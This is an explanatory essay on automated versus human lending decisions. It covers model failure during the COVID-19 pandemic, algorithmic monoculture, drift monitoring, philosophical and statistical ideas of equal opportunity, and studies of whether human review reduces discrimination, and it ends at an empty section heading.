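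In both the July 2025 draft of *When Models Fail* and the September version, automated loans did worse relative to officers' loans after the pandemic began. The July draft also reported that automated loans had performed better before the pandemic and that loan terms had not changed after it began, but the September version revised both findings. Khoei extended the comparison to loans made up to three years after the pandemic began and found a narrower gap for the later loans, perhaps because lenders had updated their models.

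### Online lenders that stopped lending

Some lenders without loan officers responded to the pandemic by barely lending at all. Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025), in *Models behaving badly*, studied a platform that connects small businesses with online lenders. In March 2020, applications more than doubled at their peak and the applicants' credit quality improved, yet the number of offers fell to less than a tenth of its earlier peak. The lenders did not shift toward applicants with higher scores, and the terms they offered hardly depended on how exposed a business was to the pandemic. They seem to have kept using their old models until they realized the models no longer worked, and then stopped.

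The same researchers, Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, had earlier put more weight on lenders' access to funding in *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (2021, revised 2022). They point out that online lenders have no deposits to lend and struggle to raise money for new loans when their existing loans lose value. The chance that an application received an offer fell from 48.2% to 14.4% during March, and it fell about as much for strong applicants as for weak ones. Lenders with the riskiest borrowers tended to stop first. Uncertainty about applicants does not easily explain why more cautious lenders kept making offers to businesses that less cautious lenders had turned down.

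That evidence favors the funding explanation, so the collapse doesn't show that loan officers would have kept lending. An officer who knows that a restaurant will survive can't make it a loan if the lender has no money. Banks did keep lending to small businesses, but they had deposits as well as relationships with their borrowers.

### When lenders make the same mistakes

An applicant whom one lender wrongly refuses can still get a loan from another, but only if the second lender doesn't make the same mistake. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 10% of reliable applicants and officers wrongly refuse 20%. If every applicant tries three lenders that all use the model, the same 10% are refused each time and get no loan. If the lenders instead use officers whose mistakes are unrelated, only 0.8% get no loan (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), even though each officer wrongly refuses more applicants than the model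 does.

Scattered mistakes also help applicants who would default. Suppose the lenders' shared model wrongly approves 10% of these applicants, while three loan officers each wrongly approve 20%, independently of one another. Then 10% can get a loan from the lenders using the model, and 49% can get one from at least one of the officers. Lenders therefore pay for some of the protection that scattered mistakes give reliable applicants.

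Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that it can make decisions worse even without a shock. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking that both can share. If both use the shared ranking, the second firm often has to hire the candidate ranked second. If it used its own ranking instead, it would have an independent ranking of the remaining candidates. Under certain conditions, and if the shared ranking is only somewhat more accurate, this independence improves the two firms' combined hires more than the extra accuracy does. Yet each firm does better by choosing the shared ranking, whatever the other does.

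The effect shrinks as the algorithm improves, because a perfect ranking would give the firms the two best candidates. If credit models now far outperform loan officers, the effect is a weak reason to go back to officers.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend the use of one algorithm by many firms against some objections. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. They extend this to credit, on the grounds that lenders have limited money to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. But a lender with a cutoff for default risk refuses everyone above it, even if it has money left. Hedden and Raghavan accept that when all firms apply a fixed threshold, a person has a better chance with several algorithms than with one. Their argument therefore fits lenders that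 are short of money better than lenders that are short of applicants they consider safe.

They also doubt that human mistakes are as scattered as critics assume. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, and loan officers may well share biases too. When a credit bureau reports an inflated score, officers at every bank see the same wrong number.

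Direct evidence from credit is scarce, and the closest measurements come from other fields. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank résumés, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. The simulation had no measure of whether those applicants suited the job, so some may have been rightly rejected. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) compared the outputs of commercial image, speech and text systems with correct answers, and found that the systems fail on the same cases more often than chance would predict. Part of that overlap may come from cases that are hard for any system.

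### Whether to keep officers in reserve

If officers handle shocks better than the model, a lender could automate decisions in normal times and hand them back to officers in a crisis, but it would need enough officers to do so. The lender in the earlier example receives 100,000 applications a year and has time to review 10,000. To review them all, it would need ten times as many officers. It would have to pay most of them in normal times, when they would have no applications to review, and they would lose skill without practice.

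Khoei reports that mixed lenders moved only a few loans to officers during the pandemic, reducing the automated share by 2.6 percentage points. Khoei attributes the small shift to overstretched staff and the time needed to hire and train more. Even this shift is uncertain, because the label in Khoei's table describes a change at fully automated lenders relative to mixed ones, which doesn't match the text. At Nissan and Volkswagen, the automated share near the thresholds seems to have risen from about 28% to 41%.

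A lender could instead watch for drift and change the model's settings. A common measure is the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each group before and after. For each group, the lender multiplies the change in its share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, then adds up the results. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives 0.2 as the typical threshold for a significant shift. During the pandemic, the share of Americans with scores below 620 fell from about 23% to 18%. With just two groups, above and below 620, the index is:

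(0.18 − 0.23) × ln(0.18/0.23) + (0.82 − 0.77) × ln(0.82/0.77) ≈ 0.015

The figure is far below the alarm level, though dividing people into more groups would raise it. The index also doesn't change when people with the same score become riskier. Some software estimates a model's accuracy from the model's own probabilities, which is misleading in this situation. If a model gives 1,000 borrowers a 10% chance of default and 150 of them will default, the software still predicts 100 defaults.

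Retraining the model sooner would not have solved the problem either. Relief programs kept late payments near record lows early in the pandemic, so a model trained on those months would have learned that risky borrowers almost always pay.

Tightening the cutoff works faster. If the lender with the 20% cutoff suspects that defaults will run at one and a half times the model's estimates, it can refuse everyone above 13.3% the same day. American lenders seem to have done something like this. The Federal Reserve (2022) found that many low-score car loans that lenders would normally have made were missing during the pandemic. Khoei's officers appear to have mostly capped loan amounts and loan-to-value ratios, which a committee could have done without anyone reviewing individual applications. But these rules are crude, because a lower cutoff treats a nurse and a waiter with the same predicted default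 probability alike, even if only the waiter's employer has closed.

The lender can also suspend the model. People on or over the loop should make that decision, because an officer can't tell from one file that the whole model has gone wrong. But unless someone else can decide the applications, suspending the model means refusing everyone, as many of the online lenders in effect did.

A few officers would still be useful for finding out what has changed. A lender could have them phone 500 randomly chosen applicants a month, which would take about 250 hours. In April 2020 they would probably have heard about closed restaurants and cut hours within days, long before any of those loans could default. The committee could then have tightened the rules for the workers most at risk without affecting the nurse's loan. The regular calls would also better prepare the officers to take over some decisions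 if the lender had to suspend the model.

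## What equal opportunity asks of a lending decision

So far, a good lending decision has meant one that forecasts repayment well and earns the lender money. A lender could meet that standard and still reject applicants who would repay far more often in one group than in another. Whether this is unfair, and who should correct it, depends on what equal opportunity means. Philosophers disagree about its meaning, and computer scientists also use the term for a statistic.

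### Three political ideas

Formal equality of opportunity requires whoever hands out a position or benefit to accept applications from anyone and judge them only on relevant merits. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity*, by the philosopher Richard Arneson, says that a bank that lends for investment should consider all applicants and choose among them by expected profit. The bank violates the ideal if it refuses someone out of prejudice, but not if it refuses them because of a poor payment record, whatever caused the record.

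It is unclear what counts as "relevant merits." Suppose two applicants have identical files, but people in the first applicant's group default more often than others with the same file. A lender maximizing expected profit would choose the second applicant, but formal equality was supposed to end selection by group membership. Arneson's entry rules out wrongfully discriminatory means of selection, so expected profit can't be the only test. The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes using a trait as a reason in itself from using it as a proxy for something else, and people who accept formal equality can disagree about using proxies.

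Under the political philosopher John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, summarize this as "Equally talented babies should have equal life prospects". The principle therefore applies to schools and other influences on people's prospects long before they apply for a loan. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) adds that it covers access to positions in society, not the distribution of all goods. A car loan is not a position, but a loan to open a shop comes closer because it helps decide who can become a shop owner.

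In an essay for Boston Review, the economist John Roemer argues that society should compensate people for what follows from circumstances beyond their control, but not for what follows from their own choices. To separate the two, a society lists the circumstances for which it won't hold people responsible and groups people who share them into "types". It then judges how responsibly people acted by comparing them only with others of their type. In Roemer's example, the typical 60-year-old professor has smoked for 8 years and the typical steelworker of the same age for 30. Roemer considers the two equally responsible and would have society pay the same share of their medical costs.

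Roemer's account of effort could also apply to payment records. Suppose the typical applicant from a well-off family has had one late payment, and the typical applicant from a poor family has had four. An applicant from a poor family with two late payments has done better than most applicants from poor families, while an applicant from a well-off family with one late payment is only average for that group. On Roemer's account, the first applicant has tried harder, but a credit model that counts late payments would rate the second as safer.

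Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, turns the idea into a rule for choosing public policy. For each level of effort, the rule finds the type with the worst outcome, and the best policy is the one that makes the average of those worst outcomes as high as possible:

best policy = the one that maximizes the average, over effort levels, of the lowest outcome across types

Suppose that under one policy, well-off people earn 30 with low effort and 50 with high effort, while poor people earn 15 and 25. A second policy changes these incomes to 26 and 42 for the well-off and 20 and 30 for the poor. If half of each type makes a high effort, the average for the worse-off type rises from 20 to 25, so Roemer's rule ranks the second policy higher, even though total income falls slightly. People who try harder still earn more under the second policy.

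Roemer concedes that the method does not distinguish effort from luck. In a credit decision, it would therefore treat a borrower who missed payments after an accident as having made less effort.

### When injustice has damaged the payment record

Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. By age 30, 73% of Black Americans had been at least 90 days late on a debt in the previous four years, compared with 36% of white Americans. The most common problem was an unpaid phone, television or utility bill. Income and wealth explained at most 10% to 35% of the gaps between groups. Childhood seems to matter more. The researchers estimate that where people grow up causes at least half of the difference between hometowns, based on comparing people whose families moved when they were different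 ages.

The study does not measure how much past injustice contributed to these gaps. But people don't choose where they grow up, so at least part of a poor record reflects circumstances in Roemer's sense.

A lender that follows formal equality can use credit records as they stand, provided it treats them all alike. Under this ideal, any discrimination that damaged a record was wrong, but the lender does not have to make up for it. On Rawls's view, society failed when it gave equally able children unequal starts, and most of the remedy should come in childhood. Roemer would also compensate these children as adults for the part of their disadvantage that is due to circumstances.

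None of the three principles requires a lender to approve someone who will default. An applicant may have tried harder than anyone else from her background and still be unable to afford the installments. Her effort affects what society owes her, but a loan she can't repay is a bad way to provide it.

### Equal opportunity as a statistic

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a test that a lender can apply to its decisions. Among applicants who would repay, each group should have the same chance of approval:

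P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B)

Suppose 1,000 applicants in each group would repay. The lender approves 900 of them in group A and 750 in group B, a gap of 15 percentage points. It wrongly refuses 100 applicants in group A and 250 in group B. Equalized odds, a stricter version of equal opportunity, also requires equal approval rates among the applicants who would default.

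Demographic parity is a different test because it requires equal approval rates among all applicants in each group. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could pass it by choosing carefully in one group and approving unqualified people in the other. If the groups default at different rates, even a model that predicted every outcome correctly would fail the test. A third test, calibration, requires a given predicted default probability to correspond to the same actual default rate in every group.

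The statistic shares a name with the political idea but leaves out much of it. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) describes Rawls's version as equal prospects for people who make the same effort, whatever their circumstances. The statistical test would come close to this if repayment measured effort, but repayment also depends on circumstances. A lender could pass the test by approving 90% of reliable applicants in both groups, even though childhood poverty had left one group with far fewer reliable applicants. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* suggests that Rawls's idea is closer to equal approval rates in a society where opportunities are already truly equal.

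The gap is also hard to measure because lenders can't see whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Hardt and colleagues avoided this problem in their case study by looking at whether people paid their existing debts.

### Why the measures conflict

The 15-point gap can arise even when the model treats both groups alike. Suppose the model gives every applicant a default probability of either 6.25% or 33.3%, and both figures are correct in both groups. The lender gains 15 on a good loan and loses 60 on a bad one, as before, so it approves every applicant whose default probability is below 20%.

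| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a default probability of 6.25% (approved) | 960 | 800 |
| Of these, would repay | 900 | 750 |
| Applicants with a default probability of 33.3% (refused) | 150 | 375 |
| Of these, would repay | 100 | 250 |
| Default rate among all applicants | 9.9% | 14.9% |
| Approval rate | 86.5% | 68.1% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 90% | 75% |

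The model is calibrated and the cutoff is the same for everyone, yet both approval measures show a gap. More people in group B have files that look risky, including more of those who would repay. Perfect prediction would remove the gap among applicants who would repay, but overall approval rates would still differ, at 90.1% for group A and 85.1% for group B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict is general. Call a group's default rate b, the average default probability the model gives to people who repay x, and the average it gives to people who default y. If the model is calibrated, its average over the whole group must equal b:

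b = (1 − b) × x + b × y

This rearranges to b × (1 + x − y) = x. If x and y are the same in both groups, b must be the same too, unless the model is perfect and gives 0 to everyone who repays and 1 to everyone who defaults. So when default rates differ, an imperfect calibrated model must give the two groups different average probabilities for repayers, defaulters or both. In the table, the average predicted probability for repayers is 9% in group A and 13% in group B.

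*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) states a similar result for three conditions: equal scores overall, equal scores among people with the same outcome, and scores that mean the same in each group. When default rates differ between groups, no useful but imperfect score meets any two of these conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that their own theorem applies equally to scores that people assign, so replacing the model with loan officers wouldn't avoid it.

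The conflict also appears in real credit scores. Bakker and colleagues found that among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers and 47% of white borrowers fell seriously behind on a debt within four years. By the standard of calibration, the score understated Black borrowers' risk. But Black borrowers also had lower scores than white borrowers with the same later outcome, which makes the score appear to overstate their risk. An abstract of the 2025 version of *Credit Access in the United States* reports that the two kinds of test lead to opposite conclusions.

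### What it costs to close the gap

A lender can keep a calibrated model and still equalize approval among reliable applicants, but *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) notes that this usually requires a different decision rule for each group. In the example, the lender could approve 225 of the 375 riskier applicants in group B, chosen at random. Of these, 150 would repay and 75 would default. This would close the gap but reduce the lender's profit by 2,250, or about 12%. The lender would also approve people in group B while refusing people in group A with the same default probability.

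The lender could close the gap more cheaply by refusing 160 of the safer applicants in group A. It would lose 150 good loans and avoid 10 bad ones, at a cost of 1,650. Reliable applicants in both groups would then have a 75% approval rate, but nobody in group B would be better off. A lender that told its software to equalize the rates at the lowest cost would get this result.

Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost of several rules using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. They assumed a lender that breaks even when 18% of borrowers default.

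| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cutoff for each group | 100% |
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

Under a single cutoff, Black applicants who would repay were much less likely to get a loan than other applicants who would repay. When approval rates were equalized across groups, they were more likely to get one. The scores are old and the lender is hypothetical, so a lender today would face different costs. Equal opportunity would cost a lender less if its score were more accurate.

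### Accuracy does not choose the objective

These conflicts support using human judgment even if officers predict no better than the model. A more accurate model still makes some mistakes, and the lender has to decide which ones matter most and who should bear them. Each measure has a reasonable case behind it, and Kleinberg and colleagues, who prove that the measures conflict, deliberately don't recommend one. Someone who can answer for the choice therefore has to make it, including when the choice is to keep the most profitable cutoff.

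A model's overall accuracy may be a poor guide to how it treats different groups. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans that an American online lender had approved and priced automatically. They built their own version of the lender's risk model, which did not use race or gender, and found that it underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. Adding race and gender, which they had inferred largely from names, corrected both errors. This raised the AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667, but it would have lowered the approval rate by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and raised it by 1.5 points for women. American law forbids the second model, but a lender comparing the two by AUC would have had almost no reason to prefer either.

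Statistics can't always show whether a gap is unfair, either. Hardt and colleagues describe two models. One marks applicants down for a trait that only indicates their group, such as the language they speak at home. The other marks them down for low wealth, which directly affects whether they can repay. Both can produce the same scores and outcomes for each group, so no test of those figures can tell the models apart. Someone has to find out what information the model uses and why that information predicts default. The French financial supervisor similarly distinguishes a disparity from discrimination, which requires a judgment about norms and context to establish (ACPR, 2026).

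This supports human control over the model's objective and cutoffs, but does not by itself support having an officer review each case. Equal opportunity in the statistical sense is a property of many decisions together. An officer reviewing one refused file from group B can't tell whether the applicant is among the 250 who would repay or the 125 who wouldn't. If every officer tried to correct the gap by instinct, some would approve too many applicants and others too few, and people with the same file would get different answers. A committee overseeing the model can see the whole gap, decide what to do about it and apply that decision to everyone.

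Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, gives an example of setting fairness in the model. The study used 20,000 applications to an online lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. It compared a disadvantaged group, defined by ethnicity and social and economic position, with other applicants. The disparate-impact ratio in the table is the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by that of the others, so a ratio of 0.67 means the disadvantaged group was approved at about two-thirds the rate of other applicants.

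| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The regression approved reliable applicants in the disadvantaged group at a rate 16.5 percentage points lower than other reliable applicants (an equal-opportunity difference of −0.165), even though it did not use the sensitive characteristics. The neural network predicted default better but widened the gap in approvals. Adversarial debiasing trains a model so that a second model can't easily predict an applicant's group from the first model's output. Another method, reweighing, gives some past cases more influence in training. It raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 0.011.

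These improvements didn't require anyone to review individual applications, but someone had to decide that a ratio of 0.85 justified losing 1.1 points of AUC. Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume. That may be true of this lender, but a small loss of AUC can be expensive if it falls among applicants near the cutoff. The ratio compares groups' overall approval rates, so raising it to 0.85 doesn't show how much the 16.5-point gap among reliable applicants narrowed.

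Case review can still help by supplying information. Suppose officers phone the 375 riskier applicants in group B and identify 180 who have only a one-in-six chance of default. If the lender approves them, 150 would repay and 30 would default, earning it 450 before the cost of the calls. The approval rate among reliable applicants in group B would rise from 75% to 90%. If officers also phoned the riskier applicants in group A, with the same success, the rates would be 96% in group A and 90% in group B. The gap would shrink from 15 points to 6 without separate cutoffs for the two groups. As with any override, this works only if the officers learn something that predicts repayment.

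### How much a lender owes its applicants

One view is that a lender should estimate risk as accurately as it can, price its loans to match and leave redistribution to the state. Formal equality requires little more, and Roemer also treats correcting unequal opportunity as a job for public policy. The state can spread the cost over all taxpayers, while a lender has to pass it on to its owners or other customers. A lender that gave up 7% of its profit might also lose business to one that didn't. The state can also help people who never apply for a loan.

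The borrower's own interest also supports this view, since someone who can't repay ends up with a debt and a worse credit record. ACPR notes that customer-protection rules in banking and insurance often rely on "protection through abstention", or protecting people by not selling to them. The EU's AI Act puts more emphasis on the risk of excluding them.

Leaving the state to correct for an unlucky start only helps if the state does it. In the Boston Review essay, Roemer considers a libertarian objection that justice requires free public schools and anti-discrimination laws but no compensation for such a start. He allows that this position may be coherent but denies that it is equality of opportunity. Anyone who excuses lenders because redistribution is the state's job can't consistently say that the state should do nothing.

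The opposing view is that lenders owe applicants more than an accurate price because credit gives people access to other goods. Bakker and colleagues describe it as a way to overcome a disadvantaged start by paying for education, a small business or a home. They also find that early differences in credit scores last. When they divided young adults into fifths by credit score in 2008, the second and fourth fifths were 134 points apart, and 12 years later the same groups were still 122 points apart. A young person with a low score may therefore have trouble borrowing for years, although this doesn't show that being refused credit keeps scores low.

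Hardt and colleagues add an argument about incentives. A lender with no duty to a small group may not find it worthwhile to learn which members would repay, so it keeps refusing them. Under equal opportunity, the lender bears the cost of its own uncertainty and can reduce that cost by predicting better. This is a good reason to make lenders look harder for reliable applicants they are missing, but a weaker reason to make them lend at a loss, because a default can close off the opportunities that the loan opened. The gateway argument also applies much better to a loan for a business or a degree than to one for a holiday.

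People on both sides could therefore support the phone calls, which help the lender find reliable borrowers at a profit. They would disagree about approving 225 riskier applicants at random, since the lender expects to lose 10 on each of those loans. The state could cover that loss by paying the lender 10 per loan. Taxpayers would then bear the cost, but 75 of the borrowers would still default.

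## Whether human review reduces discrimination

A lender that has decided what fairness to different groups requires can still treat them unfairly. Its officers may judge similar applicants by different standards, or its model may misjudge one group's risk. A reviewer with the power to change decisions can also introduce their own biases, even though many people see human review as a protection against a biased model.

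### How officers and models discriminate

*Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) separates two kinds of bias in an officer's decisions. One is preference-based bias, such as a dislike of lending to men. The lender from the earlier examples should approve applicants with a default probability below 20%. An officer with this bias might act as if every loan to a man cost an extra 3, and so approve men only if their default probability is below 16%.

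Another officer may have nothing against men but overestimate how often they default, which is belief-based bias. This officer might put a man's default probability at 22% when it is really 17%, and refuse him. A good repayment record can correct this officer's estimate, but it won't change the first officer's dislike.

A model can pick up bias from past decisions. If it is trained to predict which applicants loan officers approved, it copies their standards, and even if it is trained on repayment, its data cover only the borrowers they chose. Deleting gender or race from the data doesn't solve the problem, because other facts in the file, such as occupation, can act as proxies. Deleting gender can also make the model overestimate women's risk, if women repay more often than men with otherwise identical files.

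### What happened when officers lost their discretion

In *Discriminatory Lending*, Brock and De Haas tested 334 Turkish loan officers for gender bias by giving them real small-business applications and randomly varying the applicant's gender. *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* (Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega, 2026) cites that experiment as evidence that officers demand different collateral from women and men, and that younger and less experienced officers show more bias.

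Arraiz and colleagues' own study compares loan officers with an automated system. In 2012 and 2013, a large Peruvian bank gave small-business owners a psychometric test. Owners who scored above a threshold automatically received a loan offer, and their score determined the amount. Everyone else went through the usual process, in which an officer visited the business and had more say over the size of the loan. The study compared women and men who scored just below the threshold with those who scored just above it.

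Below the threshold, the bank offered loans to about 80% of both women and men. But 48% of the men took out a new loan within six months, and the share was 18 percentage points lower among women with similar businesses. Women who borrowed received 61% less than comparable men, or about $1,800 less on an average loan of $3,000. A lender that audited only its approval rates would have missed both gaps. Above the threshold, there was no statistically significant gap in offers, borrowing or loan size. Women were less likely to default than men on both sides of the threshold, so higher risk does not explain their smaller loans.

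The evidence that officers treated women worse is indirect, because the researchers saw the loans people took out, often from other lenders, rather than the terms the officers offered. The bank's own figures for loan size cover fewer borrowers and show a gap in the same direction that is not statistically significant. The evidence that automation closed the borrowing gap is imprecise, with an estimated change of 21 percentage points and a margin of error of about 23 points either way. The bank was new to small-business lending, so its officers may have shown more bias than experienced ones would.

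American evidence on racial discrimination is mixed. Arraiz and colleagues cite *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024), by Howell and colleagues, as evidence that less human involvement can reduce prejudice against borrowers from racial minorities. That study looked at government-guaranteed small-business loans made during the pandemic, so lenders had little reason to worry about default. This makes prejudice easier to separate from caution about risk, but the study is a weaker guide to ordinary lending, where a model has to forecast repayment. Arraiz and colleagues also cite Bartlett and colleagues (2022) and Bertrand and Weill (2021), who found no reduction in racial discrimination at online lenders that use algorithms.

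### Bias in lending without officers

Coots and colleagues audited an automated American lender that had no loan officers, so officers could not have caused any disparities in its lending. Their main test compares the profit on loans to different groups. If a lender prices risk accurately, each group's loans should earn about the same return. A group whose loans earn more is paying too much for its level of risk.

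Comparing default rates between groups would be a misleading test for discrimination. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose chance of defaulting is below 20%, and most approved applicants have a 5% chance in one group and a 15% chance in another. The second group will default about three times as often, even though the lender applied the same cutoff to both.

Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Relative to their risk, women were therefore charged too much and Black borrowers too little. The lender had not planned this, since it aimed for higher returns on riskier loans and its average targets for men and Black borrowers were among the highest. The gap also doesn't seem to come from some groups shopping around more for good offers, because it remained when Coots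 and colleagues simulated every approved applicant accepting the first offer.

The likely cause is the error in the risk model described earlier. Using race and gender to correct that error would have raised Black borrowers' average interest rate by 0.8 percentage points, so correcting a model's bias does not always help the group that discrimination law is meant to protect.

The profit test covers only loans the lender made, so it would miss a lender that refused reliable applicants from one group but charged a fair price to those it approved. The audit also can't show whether officers would have done better, though they could hardly have spotted such a small error in a single file.

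### How much bias a model inherits

Hu and colleagues measured how much bias passes from people to a model. They studied an Asian microloan platform whose employees decided 311,200 applications between 2015 and 2017 without any AI. They used repeat applications to distinguish bias in evaluators' beliefs about borrowers from a preference for one gender, since only the beliefs should change as borrowers repay.

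The evaluators' preferences and their beliefs about repayment were both biased in favor of women. Women on the platform did repay better than men, but the evaluators gave this too much weight. The platform approved every applicant for one month, so the researchers could also observe repayment by applicants whom the evaluators would have refused. Among applicants who would repay, the evaluators' approval rate was 9.69 percentage points higher for women than for men. In a simulation, removing the preference bias cut this gap to 6.94 points, and removing the belief bias cut it to 5.14. Removing both cut it to 2.48 points and raised expected profit by 6%.

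The researchers then trained a model on the loans that the evaluators had approved. Its gap was 7.49 points, smaller than the evaluators', and its expected profit was 11% higher. When they trained it on simulated decisions with both biases removed, the gap fell to 5.57 points, so by that measure only about a quarter of the model's gap came from the evaluators' biases. Much of the rest may reflect women's better repayment, since an accurate model will produce such a gap when groups default at different rates.

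The table shows how many percentage points more often reliable women were approved than reliable men.

| Applicants | Evaluators | Model trained on their loans |
|---|---|---|
| New, actual decisions | 12.31 | 6.86 |
| New, both human biases removed | 2.04 | 3.98 |
| Repeat, actual decisions | 5.13 | 2.05 |
| Repeat, both human biases removed | 2.70 | 1.94 |

Hu and colleagues suggest training evaluators to be free of bias, then having them assess new applicants while the model assesses repeat applicants. But the researchers got the 2.04-point gap by removing bias from simulated evaluators, not by training real ones. The real evaluators' gap on new applicants was nearly twice the model's, so until a lender has shown that its training works, the results support using the model for both new and repeat applicants.

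### The European Commission's experiment

These studies compare people with models. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre instead tested people who made the final decision after receiving a model's advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. For the lending task, each applicant received a loan of 100 units of experimental money (worth €4.30), which grew to 300 units. Applicants could then send back any amount, and they returned 108 units on average. For the hiring task, they added up numbers for five minutes.

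The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI based its predictions on age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality.

Next, 1,411 professionals, 705 from banking and the rest from human resources, each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third had no AI, a third the fair AI and a third the generic AI. The AI gave each applicant an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic it used. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The bankers' pay depended on how much one of their chosen applicants sent back.

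The warning made no detectable difference. Participants followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Even when the AI graded one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

Yet the advice still changed who was chosen:

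| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Bias in favor of women | No clear bias | Bias in favor of men |
| Nationality | Bias in favor of Germans | Little change | Stronger bias in favor of Germans |

The fair AI thus reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. The generic AI's effect on gender bias is less certain. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a longer report on the same experiment, describes it in one place as a new bias against women and in another as a weaker bias in their favor. The clearest reversal was among male participants. Italian participants showed no bias against Italians without AI but became biased against them with the generic AI.

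The table combines hiring and lending. Without AI, the bankers showed no bias by gender or nationality, and gave more weight to income. The estimates of how each AI changed these biases do not separate the two professions, so they can't show how far the generic AI would have biased lending alone. The longer report does give separate repayment results for the bankers, on each loan of 100:

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
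|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid by the applicants whom the bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Repaid by the applicants whom the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

The bankers did about as well as they would have by choosing at random, with or without AI. They would have earned more by following the AI's advice, and the biased advice would have earned them the most. However, the researchers did not test their models on a separate group of applicants, so the models' advantage may be smaller than it looks.

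Bankers and human-resources staff who had said beforehand that they preferred women or Italians chose them more often, and these preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one. In later interviews, 13 participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer advice on when to override the AI and for feedback on how their decisions turned out.

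### When reviewers reduced the gap

Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a better result from a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators improved on the machine's decisions only when they had both extensive information and the machine's explanations, and that combination also narrowed the gap between women and men. Lu and Zhang attribute the narrower gap to the same "active rethinking" that helped evaluators correct the machine's mistakes.

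The Commission's participants had explanations too, in the form of a grade for each characteristic, but they knew only six facts about each applicant. The generic AI used all six. The fair AI used all except gender and nationality, so participants who overrode it based on information it lacked could hardly avoid discriminating.

The Commission's experiment therefore resembles the condition in which Lu and Zhang's evaluators had explanations but little information, and the evaluators added nothing in that condition either. The difference in information may help explain why the two experiments' overall results differ, but the setting may also matter, because one experiment involved real loans and the other a game between strangers.

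Lu and Zhang also found that people were most useful on cases whose details did not fit a clear pattern, while the machine could handle borderline cases. This is another reason not to limit referrals to applications near the cutoff.

Reviewers also need a reason to look for bias. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on $10,000 loans with an AI's help. According to Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, the 2,512 participants were recruited online, and the borrowers were unemployed people who needed money for living expenses. Participants were more likely to override the AI's most profitable recommendation when an explanation showed that the AI had marked down female or non-white borrowers.

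But when participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations. They avoided the explanations less when these seemed purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden, which suggests that participants didn't want to know about discrimination they would profit from. At the Chinese small-business lender, judging officers partly on defaults seemed to reduce favoritism toward borrowers from their own province. Chan's results suggest that such incentives could also make officers less willing to question a profitable bias in the model. A lender could avoid part of this problem by showing every reviewer the explanation instead of waiting for them to ask.

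### Review compared with correcting the model

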